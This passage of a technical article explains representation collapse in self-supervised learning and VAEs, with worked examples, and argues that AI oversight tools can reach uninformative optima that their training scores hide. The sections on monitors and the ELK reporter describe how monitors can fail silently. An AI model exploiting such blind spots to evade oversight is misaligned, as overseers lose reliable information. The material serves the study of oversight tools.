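# Representation collapse and degenerate optima in self-supervised learning, and what they warn about AI oversight tools

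## How an uninformative tool can satisfy its training objective

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) describes two common versions. In one, which is used to train large language models, a developer hides a word in a text and trains the network to predict it. In the other, the developer makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to represent both copies alike. Developers usually set the task only to obtain the representation that the network builds while doing it, which they can reuse for other tasks. Representation collapse is a failure in which the network scores very well on the training task with a representation that carries little or no information about the inputs.

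An *encoder* is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its code or embedding, and a *latent* is one coordinate of that code. A *decoder* turns the code back into an estimate of the input. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a network does at its training task, and the *training objective* is the rule that defines this number. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly works out which small change to each adjustable weight in the network would reduce the loss, then makes those changes.

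An *activation* is the vector of numbers inside a neural network at one layer and one position in the text. A language model turns words into activations, computes with them and turns the result back into words, but people cannot read these numbers. An *oversight tool* is a trained instrument that people use to learn what an AI system, called the *target model*, represents, intends or is doing. Some oversight tools, called probes, are small classifiers that classify an activation. Others, such as the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists among existing methods, break an activation into simpler parts.

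Labels are hard to get for oversight tools because nobody has a list of what a model really intends. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that methods that need labels work only where researchers can obtain the truth about an activation. This makes self-supervised tools attractive, but they can fail in the same ways as other self-supervised models.

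The last term is *mutual information*, which measures how much seeing one variable tells an observer about another. For an input X and an output Z it is

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) ln [ p(x, z) / ( p(x) p(z) ) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent, so a tool that gives the same output for every input has none. No later processing of Z can put the missing information back.

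### A monitor that always answers "safe"

Suppose a company trains a monitor on traffic in which 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. This rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

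A monitor that answers "safe" to everything is right 99.9% of the time. Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, though, which is the average of −ln(the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer). Flat certainty would be disastrous on that measure, because one harmful item with a stated probability of zero makes the loss infinite. The constant monitor therefore states a probability of harm of 0.001 for every item, which anyone would read as "safe". Its cross-entropy is

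−0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0069 + 0.0010 = 0.0079 nats.

A perfect monitor would score 0, so a monitor that gives no information about individual items scores only about 0.008 nats worse. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, an equally uninformative monitor would score ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and its developers would notice the problem at once.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that, at one setting, caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of text in the test data and flagged 5.44% of benign traces (a trace is the record of a whole interaction). Chunks and traces are different units, but suppose for illustration that both rates held for single items. If 100 of 100,000 items were harmful, the probe would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 5,435 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 94.6%,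 while a monitor that labeled every item harmless would be 99.9% accurate.

The probe is nevertheless far more useful. Its flags would carry about 0.0025 nats of mutual information with the truth, a little under a third of the maximum possible, while the constant carries none. Converting the flags into well-calibrated probabilities would give a cross-entropy of about 0.0055. So accuracy ranks the constant above the probe, and although cross-entropy ranks them correctly, the margin is easy to overlook on a loss curve.

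Benchmarks can hide the problem because their designers choose how common harm is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that benchmarks set the prevalence of misuse far above any real rate, so scores based on precision, the share of flags that are correct, are a poor guide to how a deployed monitor performs. With the probe's two rates, precision is 94% when half the items are harmful and below 2% when 1 in 1,000 is.

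### An encoder that always outputs the same vector

The second example has no labels at all. Take an image, make two views v and v′ of it, and train an encoder f to give both views the same code, with the loss

L(f) = average of ‖f(v) − f(v′)‖².

If f outputs the same vector c for every image, then f(v) − f(v′) = c − c = 0 for every pair, and the loss is zero. A squared distance cannot be negative, so no encoder can achieve a lower loss. But the vector has zero mutual information with the image, so a classifier working from it would have to give the same answer for a cat and a lorry.

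*VICReg* (2021), which proposes one remedy, calls preventing collapse the main challenge for methods that train two networks to agree on different views. The risk comes from the form of the objective, and newer designs have not removed it. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a deterministic objective for predicting one view's code from the other's is still vulnerable to collapse when used alone.

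The constant encoder attains the best possible loss, whereas the constant monitor only comes close to the best possible cross-entropy. Both are examples of a *degenerate optimum*, a setting that scores at or near the best value of the training objective even though the output lacks the information the tool is meant to provide.

### Why training can end there

People often run together three different causes of such an outcome, and the remedies for them are different.

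One cause is that the uninformative solution is a *true optimum*, as with the constant encoder. In principle, an encoder whose code depended only on what the two views share would also reach zero loss, but any such encoder trained in practice leaves some disagreement between the views, so the constant encoder scores better. More data and longer training do not fix this. Engineers have to change the objective or rely on training not reaching the optimum.

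Training can avoid the constant solution even when the objective allows it. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained image encoders on such an objective and did not observe training converge to the constant solution. A linear classifier trained on the resulting codes reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. *Barlow Twins* (2021) describes methods of this kind as having trivial solutions that they avoid through implementation choices or the way learning unfolds. Showing that a bad optimum exists therefore does not show that training will reach it, which needs separate evidence.

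*Training dynamics* are a separate cause of failure, in which a better, informative solution exists but training gets stuck before reaching it. If the monitor starts by giving every item a probability of one half, its loss is 0.693. Learning only that harm is rare lowers the loss to 0.008, which is almost 99% of the possible improvement, and the remaining loss gives gradient descent little signal. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) identifies a related pressure in variational autoencoders, models whose codes contain deliberate random noise. A decoder that doesn't use the code avoids the noise, which biases optimization towards leaving the code unused.

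The remaining cause is a *tie*, in which an informative and an uninformative solution have the same loss, so the objective favours neither. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) constructed an example in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. Each input is a string of values, all +1 or −1, and only the first few determine the label. To make a view of an input, they multiplied the other values by a random factor between 0 and 1. They used a contrastive loss, which rewards codes that agree for two views of the same input and differ between inputs. They showed that two encoders can have exactly the same loss, 4.939, even though a linear classifier gets 100% of the labels right from one encoder's codes and 50%, no better than chance, from the other's.

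Such a tie is possible because multiplying by a positive factor leaves every sign intact, so an encoder can recover the original input from any view. It can then assign the good encoder's codes to the inputs in a shuffled order. Two views of one input still have matching codes, and the codes are as far apart as before, so the loss stays the same, but the label no longer follows from the code. The loss looks like an even worse guide in the networks that Saunshi and colleagues trained. A linear encoder ended at a loss of 5.134 and supported 99.5% accuracy, while a more flexible network reached a lower loss, 5.039, but supported only 74.1%.

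More data of the same kind cannot break a tie. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general reason. Write o for everything on record and z for a hidden attribute, such as what a model intends. Any rule q(z | o) for guessing z from o yields a complete model of the world,

p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o),

and summing over z returns the same p(o) whichever rule one picked. The records fit all the rules equally well. Only an extra assumption, or some different kind of observation, can separate them. Nor is this confined to hidden intentions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small trained networks in which many different circuits (parts of the network) accounted perfectly for the same behaviour, and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

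### What the overseer gets

The outcomes differ as much as the causes. Let X be the activation a tool takes in, Y the fact the overseer wants to know, and Z the tool's output.

With *empty output*, Z has little or no mutual information with X. Both constants above are examples. This is the easiest failure to catch, since anyone who looks at a hundred outputs will see that they are all the same.

A tool can instead be *informative about the wrong thing*: Z depends on X, perhaps strongly, but carries little information about Y. The best-known oversight example is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple scenes in which people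 know the answer for sure. One possible reporter, the honest one, translates what the AI has worked out about the room. Another, called the human simulator, computes what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on the training scenes and have identical loss. They give different answers when a thief tampers with the camera, which is the case the reporter is meant for. The human simulator's answers are highly informative about human beliefs, but they don't help anyone whose beliefs are mistaken. If the people labelling the training scenes make mistakes, the simulator copies them and scores better than the honest reporter, so it becomes the optimum instead of tying for it.

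A milder version occurs in ordinary interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists it as a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim. For example, a researcher uses a probe to show that a concept can be decoded from an activation, then reports that the network uses that concept.

The failure is hardest to notice when a tool's output contains the right information in a misleading form. For example, a tool that describes activations in words might consistently write "hostile" for friendly and "friendly" for hostile. Its descriptions would have as much mutual information with the truth as an accurate tool's, because swapping labels one for one loses no information. A decoder trained alongside it would learn to undo the swap and rebuild the activation, but a human reader would be wrong every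 time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The researchers state that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and they rely on the starting point of training and a penalty term to keep it interpretable. They find that the explanations grow more informative over training, but they also see confabulation, meaning specific claims in a tool's output that its source contradicts or does not support. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, the explanation may wrongly say that the text mentions a particular king. A reader cannot tell from a single explanation that the theme is right and the detail is false.

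### The argument

"Uninformative" covers all the outcomes just described, since an overseer cannot rely on the tool in any of them. The argument that the warning from self-supervised learning applies to oversight tools has four premises.

1. The training objective of an oversight tool contains no term for what the overseer needs to know.
2. Some uninformative solutions score as well on that objective as informative ones, or very nearly as well.
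3. Training can arrive at such a solution.
4. Nobody can tell from the training score that it has done so.

An overseer cannot conclude from a good training score alone that the tool provides any reliable information about the target model.

Each premise may hold for one tool and objective but fail for another. The first needs some care when applied to probes trained on labelled examples, because those labels do represent what the overseer wants, at least in the cases people could label. One can often settle the second on paper by constructing an example, as with the constant encoder. The third needs experiments. The fourth is the least obvious, because the training score is sometimes a good guide. For example, in *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) designed an objective for image encoders whose loss correlates strongly with how well a linear classifier then performs on ImageNet. They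 also observe that some older safeguards against collapse can reach their minimum while the embeddings are degenerate.

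## Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns its codes as part of a model of how the data could have arisen. The model draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, and a decoder turns that code into a distribution p(x | z) over inputs x. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each latent (coordinate of z). For each input, an encoder outputs a distribution q(z | x) over codes, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each latent, and training draws a code from it. In posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, so the code carries no information about the input. Often only some of the latents collapse.

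### The evidence lower bound

Developers want the model to give high probability to the training data. The probability of an input is p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, an average over all possible codes, which is usually too expensive to compute. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. For any code z,

p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x),

where p(z | x) is the model's true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x. Take logarithms, add and subtract ln q(z | x), and average over codes drawn from the encoder:

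ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

E_q is the average over the encoder's codes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average of ln(q/p) over draws from q, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The last term contains the true posterior, so it is normally out of reach, but it cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that never exceeds ln p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

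ELBO = E_q[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

VAE training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a reconstruction term minus a KL term. The reconstruction term is high when the decoder gives the input a high probability given its code. The KL term penalises codes whose distribution differs from the prior.

That charge has two parts. Let q(z) be the average code distribution, which one gets by picking an input at random and then drawing a code for it. Since ln[q(z | x)/p(z)] = ln[q(z | x)/q(z)] + ln[q(z)/p(z)], averaging over the data gives

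average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(X; Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The KL penalty in the objective, averaged over the data, is the sum of the mutual information I(X; Z) between input and code and the mismatch between the average code and the prior. Each nat of information in the code therefore adds a full nat to the penalty, so using the code raises the score only if reconstruction improves by more than that. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) tracks the two terms separately during training.

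### When the decoder can do without the code

Suppose every input is a pair of bits, either 00 or 11, with equal probability, and the code is a single fair bit. An autoregressive decoder, like most language models, produces its output in sequence, so it can make the second bit depend on the first. It can match the data perfectly without using the code, by choosing the first bit at random and copying it. The reconstruction term is then ln ½ = −0.693, the KL is zero, and the ELBO is −0.693. If the code instead records which pair occurred, the reconstruction term rises to 0 but the KL rises to ln 2, so the ELBO is again −0.693.

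If the decoder models the two bits as independent given the code, it assigns each pair a probability of ¼ when the code isn't useful, for an ELBO of −1.386. A useful code raises the ELBO to −0.693, so the informative solution scores higher.

Melis and colleagues prove in general that a collapsed model can fit the data perfectly only if the decoder's independence assumptions hold for the data. They use this to explain why collapse is less common in image models that treat pixels as independent given the code, since real pixels are not independent. An autoregressive text decoder makes no such assumption, so a code that carries no information can be one of the best solutions.

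In principle, an informative code and an empty one can then reach the same ELBO. In practice the empty code has an advantage, because the ELBO falls short of ln p(x) by the gap between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. An informative encoder nearly always gets the true posterior slightly wrong. When the decoder ignores the code, the true posterior is the prior, which the encoder can match exactly.

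### A linear example

Collapse does not require a powerful decoder. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) study a VAE whose decoder only multiplies the code by a weight matrix and adds a constant and Gaussian noise of variance σ². They show that this VAE has the same best solution as probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, so one can work out by hand which latents collapse.

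Suppose the data are Gaussian with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 along three perpendicular axes, and the decoder variance σ² is fixed at 0.5. If a latent drives one axis with weight w, the model's variance along that axis is w² + σ². The best fit makes this equal to the true variance λ, so w² = λ − σ². This is impossible for the axis with variance 0.25, because the decoder's noise alone has a variance of 0.5, so the best weight is zero and the latent collapses.

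For a latent that survives, the encoder's distribution has variance σ²/λ, and its mean varies across inputs with variance 1 − σ²/λ. The KL between a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s² and the standard Gaussian is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), so the average KL is

KL = ½ ln(λ/σ²).

The KL term is ½ ln 8 = 1.04 nats for the axis with variance 4 and ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats for the axis with variance 1. The average code matches the prior exactly, so the KL term is all mutual information. The reconstruction term improves by 3.5 nats on the widest axis but only 0.5 nats on the middle one, so the latent for the middle axis gives a net gain of just 0.15 nats.

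Fixing the decoder variance at 5 makes all three latents collapse, including the one for the axis that holds 76% of the total variance. Collapse is the true optimum at that noise level, so training has not gone wrong.

Learning the decoder variance during training removes this problem, but different variances can then give the same likelihood. With three latents, the model can match the data distribution exactly at a decoder variance of either 0.25 or 0.1, so ln p(x) is the same for both. The latent for the narrowest axis has collapsed at 0.25 but carries ½ ln 2.5 = 0.46 nats at 0.1.

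In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold to nonlinear networks with Gaussian decoders. They find that complete collapse becomes stable once the decoder variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the widest axis (4 in the example above). If developers also multiply the KL term by a weight β, as in the β-VAE, the threshold applies to β times the decoder variance. The predicted thresholds were 1 for synthetic data, 23.78 for shrunken greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, and 22.15 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In each case the trained models collapsed at about the predicted point.

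The abstract describes a discontinuity in the KL, but in the results the KL falls continuously to zero and only its derivatives are discontinuous. The linear formula behaves the same way, with ½ ln(λ/σ²) falling continuously to zero as σ² rises to λ and the KL staying at zero beyond that.

The proof also covers only local stability, meaning that no small change to a collapsed model improves it, though a large change still might. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 data points are at 0 and the other is at about 22.4, which gives a variance of 0.5, and the decoder variance is fixed at 1. Collapse is stable by the criterion. But a code that only marks the rare points would improve reconstruction by about 0.25 nats on average and add only a few hundredths of a nat to the KL term. Gradient descent that starts near the collapsed state may never reach that code.

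Lucas and colleagues tested how far the linear results carry over to deep networks by training VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the decoder variance fixed at 10, 90% of the latents collapsed. At a variance of 1, 27% collapsed, and at 0.01 none did, as the linear theory would suggest. However, the model with no collapse had by far the worst ELBO of the three, about −38,600 compared with −1,022 at a variance of 1.

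They then let training adjust the variance from different starting values. Runs that started at 10, 1 and 0.01 all ended between 1.18 and 1.32. Their ELBOs were −1,022, −1,011 and −1,031, but 74%, 48% and 23% of their latents had collapsed. Because the scores differ by only about 2% while the share of collapsed latents differs by a factor of three, a developer who looked only at the score would have little idea how many latents were in use.

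### Competing explanations

He et al. credit Bowman et al. (2016) with the first detailed account of collapse, in a VAE that generated text with an autoregressive decoder. Many researchers have since blamed strong decoders, because a decoder that models the data well on its own gains very little from the latents. On a collection of Yahoo texts, He et al. measured an average −ln p(x) of 328.0 nats per text (lower is better) for a language model with no latents. An ordinary VAE with the same kind of decoder scored 329.0, and its latents had collapsed completely.

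This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same decoder can use a code when the training procedure changes. He and colleagues suspected that the encoder was learning too slowly. They trained a VAE with a single latent on synthetic sequences and, for 500 inputs, plotted the mean of the encoder's distribution against the mean of the model's true posterior. Both means began at zero for every input. The true posterior then started to vary between inputs, which means the decoder had begun to use the code, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The ELBO penalises that gap, and over time the true posterior moved back to the prior.

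To fix this, they trained the encoder almost to convergence before each update of the decoder, until the mutual information stopped rising. On the Yahoo texts the code then carried an estimated 3.0 nats and the score improved to 328.2. The experiment changed only the schedule of updates, not the model or the objective, so it is unusually good evidence that the collapse happened because ordinary training missed a better solution.

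Another suspected cause of collapse is the KL term, which is lowest when the encoder's distribution equals the prior. Lucas and colleagues prove that, for the linear VAE, the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the log likelihood, ln p(x). When the decoder variance is fixed too high, collapsed solutions are local maxima of the likelihood itself. When training can adjust the variance, they become saddle points, which gradient descent can still escape.

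*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) shows that this result fails when the decoder is even slightly nonlinear. Its example uses a dataset of two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a decoder with an added step that sets very small outputs to zero. The model can reconstruct both points perfectly, but it also has a collapsed solution that no small adjustment improves, even though training can change the decoder variance.

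They also trained plain autoencoders, which have no KL term, prior or random codes, on Fashion-MNIST with 1 to 10 hidden layers. The training error first fell with depth and then rose. A deeper network could have copied a shallower one, so training must have got stuck. In a VAE, poor reconstruction makes a large decoder variance the best choice, which causes latents to collapse to the prior, as in the linear example. The evidence for this last step is weaker. In VAEs trained on photographs of faces, more latents came close to the prior as depth increased, which fits this explanation but does not rule out others.

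Long, Cao and Cheung (2019) link posterior collapse to similarity among the encoder's features in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*. Text encoders of the time summarised a passage by the network's state after the last word, and these summaries were nearly the same for different passages. When Long and colleagues penalised that similarity in a very small model, its KL stayed above zero, while the unmodified model's KL fell almost to zero.

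*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) attributes posterior collapse to non-identifiable latent variables rather than to the networks or the training. A latent variable is non-identifiable if its value does not affect the probability of the data, and the paper proves that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when this is so. This follows from Bayes' rule. Since p(z | x) is proportional to p(z) p(x | z), the posterior equals the prior p(z) if p(x | z) does not vary with z.

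The theorem is close to a restatement of what collapse means, but it does establish that exact inference does not prevent collapse. In the paper's example, 5,000 points come from two well-separated clusters, and the model has a two-valued latent and a very flexible decoder. The model reaches the same maximum likelihood whether each latent value represents one cluster or both values represent the whole dataset. The theorem does not cover the case that He and colleagues observed partway through training, in which the true posterior is informative but the encoder's distribution has collapsed.

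Much of the disagreement comes from studying different models. If a developer has fixed the decoder variance too high, collapse is optimal and better encoder training will not prevent it. In the text models, ordinary training failed to reach better solutions, so changing the training helped.

### Measuring collapse

The simplest diagnostic is the KL of each latent. Lucas and colleagues count a latent as collapsed if its KL is below a small threshold, 0.01 nats in the figures above, for at least 99% of inputs. Another common measure is the number of active units, which are latents whose encoder mean has a variance across inputs above 0.01. Researchers also directly estimate the mutual information between inputs and latents.

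A near-zero KL shows that a latent carries almost no information about the input, at least on average, but a large KL does not show that it carries much. For example, an encoder that outputs a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 for every input has a KL of 4.5 nats from a standard normal prior but zero mutual information, because the KL comes entirely from the mismatch between the encoder's output and the prior. Something similar happens in training runs. When He and colleagues gave the KL term a low weight early in training on Yelp reviews, the KL rose while the mutual information stayed small, and the model then collapsed.

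The active units metric can count latents that carry almost no information. If a latent's mean has a variance of 0.02 across inputs and its noise has a variance of 1, the latent counts as active but carries only about 0.01 nats of information about the input.

Latents that encode rare information are a more serious problem. Suppose a latent's mean is 3 for 1 input in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, with a noise variance of 1 for every input. The variance of its mean across inputs is 0.009, so it counts as inactive, and its KL is zero for 99.9% of inputs, so it also counts as collapsed. But if those rare inputs are the harmful items that a monitor is supposed to find, this latent could be the most useful one in the model.

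Direct estimates of mutual information exclude the mismatch, but they can saturate. An estimate that compares each code with the code distributions of N sampled inputs, including its own, cannot exceed ln N, which is 3.9 nats for N = 50. He and colleagues tested four settings on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters. The KLs ranged from 10 to 70 nats, but the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.84 and 3.93. These estimates seem to have reached the estimator's ceiling, so subtracting them from the KLs would not reliably measure the mismatch.

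### Remedies and their costs

The oldest remedy is annealing, in which developers start with a small weight on the KL term and raise it to 1. Cyclical annealing repeats this several times. Other developers keep the weight below 1 permanently, or hide random words from the decoder so that it relies more on the code. Long and colleagues suggest max pooling, which builds the encoder's summary from its states at every word. The table compares these methods on the Yahoo texts for models with 32 latents.

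| Method | Source | −ln p(x) | KL | Estimated mutual information | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no latents | He and colleagues | 328.0 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | He and colleagues | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Annealing | He and colleagues | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL weight 0.4 | He and colleagues | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8 |
| KL weight 0.2 | He and colleagues | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
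| Extra encoder training and annealing | He and colleagues | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15 |
| Cyclical annealing | Long and colleagues | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Hidden words | Long and colleagues | 330.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Max pooling | Long and colleagues | 327.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9 |

Neither kind of annealing prevented collapse here. Lucas and colleagues likewise report that the posterior typically collapses again once the full KL weight returns. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that annealing cannot improve on the underlying autoencoder's reconstruction, and if that reconstruction is poor, collapsed solutions remain attractive.

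The setting with the highest KL has the worst score in the table. Hiding words gives almost the same KL and mutual information as extra encoder training with annealing, but a score 4 nats worse. These results support Long and colleagues' warning that a higher KL or more active latents are not necessarily better. Extra encoder training has the best score, but it took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on the Yahoo texts and 3.7 times as long on Yelp.

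Some methods keep the KL above zero. With free bits, training ignores the gradient of a latent's KL while that KL is below a set floor, so the latent can carry a little information without penalty. Lucas and colleagues mention reports that this makes training less stable. The delta-VAE instead restricts the encoder's distributions so that none can equal the prior. The drawback is that some KL penalty always remains, even when the latent is useless.

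Neither constraint guarantees that the latents carry information about the input. For example, if the encoder must use a variance of 0.5, its KL is at least 0.10 nats per latent, but it can reach that minimum by giving every input a mean of 0, so that the latents carry no information. Melis and colleagues prevent this by constraining the mutual information itself, but they still found a trade-off between using the latents and fitting the data.

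Wang and colleagues redesign the decoder so that different codes always give different output distributions, which rules out exact collapse of the true posterior. On their Yahoo data, the estimated mutual information rose from 0 to 1.1 nats, while the log-likelihood barely changed, from −519.7 to −519.5. The method needs much more computation, because the amount may grow with the square of the number of parameters. The guarantee also still allows near-collapse. A linear decoder with a weight of 0.001 and a noise variance of 0.5 gives every code a different output distribution, but the code carries only about a millionth of a nat of information.

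In an ordinary VAE, the code is the encoder's mean plus random noise with standard deviation σ. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) changes the noise's standard deviation to σ^λ, where λ is at least 1, but still computes the KL from σ. When σ is below 1, this reduces the noise that reaches the decoder. It also pulls the latents towards similar noise levels, which Demisse calls variance equalization. On MNIST, the number of inactive latents fell from 16 to 1 out of 30.

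The understated KL term makes the scores hard to compare. With σ = 0.8 and λ = 3, the noise that reaches the decoder has a standard deviation of 0.51. Ignoring the means, the KL term is 0.04 nats, but it would be 0.30 if it were computed from that noise. The score may therefore not be a lower bound on ln p(x).

With that reservation, Demisse's test with a strong autoregressive image decoder shows that two models can score similarly while using very different numbers of latents. The ordinary VAE scored 3.518 bits per dimension with 134 of 512 latents active, and the modified one scored 3.494 with all 512 active. But at the method's strongest setting on OMNIGLOT, Demisse found that new data generated by drawing codes from the prior became substantially worse, because the average code had drifted away from the prior.

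### Latents that ought to collapse

Some collapsed latents are not failures. If a VAE has more latents than the data require, the spare ones should match the prior, and Dai and colleagues regard this as necessary for generating good samples. Wang and colleagues fit a model with two clusters to data that have only one, and the latent that assigns points to clusters collapses because the data contain no cluster differences to encode. A remedy is therefore not better just because it activates every latent, and the same caution applies to unused dictionary entries in sparse autoencoders.

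Dai and colleagues' description of harmless collapse suggests checking whether the remaining latents still allow accurate reconstruction. This check works if the user's goal is reconstruction. In the linear example, the axis with variance 0.25 holds less than 5% of the total variance, so losing it barely affects the reconstruction error. But if the fact the user needs lies along that axis, the code has still lost it. To find out, the user has to test whether the remaining code predicts that fact, which requires some examples where the answer is known.

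## Complete and dimensional collapse in learning from paired views

An encoder that learns from paired views has no decoder and no prior, so it cannot undergo posterior collapse in the strict sense. It can, however, undergo *complete collapse*, in which it produces the same embedding for every image and so makes two views of an image agree perfectly. In *dimensional collapse*, the embeddings vary, but only within a small subspace of the available dimensions. Every successful method has some safeguard against complete collapse, but that safeguard may do little to prevent dimensional collapse.

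### Four safeguards against the constant code

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR push the codes of different images apart. For each image i in a batch of N, the other images serve as "negatives". Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, write the loss for one image as

L_i = −ln [ exp(−‖z_i − z_i′‖²/2) / ( exp(−‖z_i − z_i′‖²/2) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖²/2) ) ],

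where z_i and z_i′ are the codes of the two views of image i, and z_j is the code of another image. With a constant code every distance is zero and every exponential is 1, so the fraction is 1/N and the loss is ln N, or 5.55 for a batch of 256. If the two views agree and every other image is at a distance of 5, the loss is about 0.001. The constant code is therefore nowhere near the optimum.

The gap is smaller in practice because developers usually fix the length of every code at 1. If the negatives are at right angles to the image's own code, the loss is 4.55, only 1 nat lower than with a constant code. Dividing the similarities by a small number, called the temperature, widens the gap again.

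BYOL, the method of Grill and colleagues, and SimSiam, a simpler relative, use no negatives. Each has two copies of the encoder. The first copy encodes one view, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses this code to predict the second copy's code for the other view. A *stop-gradient* makes training treat the second code as a fixed target, so only the first copy and the predictor learn from the error. In BYOL, the second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's, while in SimSiam the two copies share weights.

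The constant code still has a loss of zero under this arrangement, but training does not simply follow the loss down to it, because training never moves the target towards the prediction. Jing and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues with an explanation in which the predictor aligns itself with the directions in which the codes vary, which helps to preserve that variation. This protection depends on the training procedure. According to Balestriero and LeCun, earlier work found that encoders of this type collapse to chance-level accuracy without the predictor and the slow-moving copy.

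Barlow Twins and VICReg add penalties on the statistics of a whole batch. Barlow Twins correlates the coordinates of the first views' codes with those of the second views' codes. It pushes the correlation between matching coordinates towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. VICReg penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, and also penalises covariance between coordinates. Both methods penalise a constant code because it has no variance.

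However, variances and covariances leave much about the distribution of codes unspecified. Suppose an encoder with two coordinates assigns each image one of four codes, (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2), and uses each code equally often. Both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, which are the ideal values, but the code carries at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about the image.

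LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, constrains the whole distribution. Its penalty pushes the embeddings towards an *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Comparing whole distributions in many dimensions is expensive, so the method picks random directions, projects the embeddings onto each, and compares the resulting single numbers with a standard normal distribution. For a direction a and a batch of B embeddings, the penalty is

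T(a) = B ∫ w(t) |φ_a(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt.

Here φ_a(t) is the average of exp(i t a·z) over the batch, exp(−t²/2) is the corresponding value for a standard normal, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The loss averages the penalty over directions and adds it to the disagreement between views, with recommended weights of 0.05 for the penalty and 0.95 for the disagreement.

With the weight in the published code, w(t) = exp(−t²/2), a batch of 256 codes that are all zero has a penalty of about 105, while a true Gaussian sample averages about 1.06. This large penalty for complete collapse lets LeJEPA do without a predictor or a slow-moving copy.

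### Why some dimensions disappear

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), using 128-dimensional embeddings. They computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. Some of these values had dropped to zero, so the encoder was not using all its dimensions, even though the negatives had kept the images apart.

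One mechanism is strong augmentation, meaning alterations that change the views a lot. The researchers analysed an encoder that only multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, and made the second view by adding random noise to the input. They showed that gradient descent changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W X, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁,

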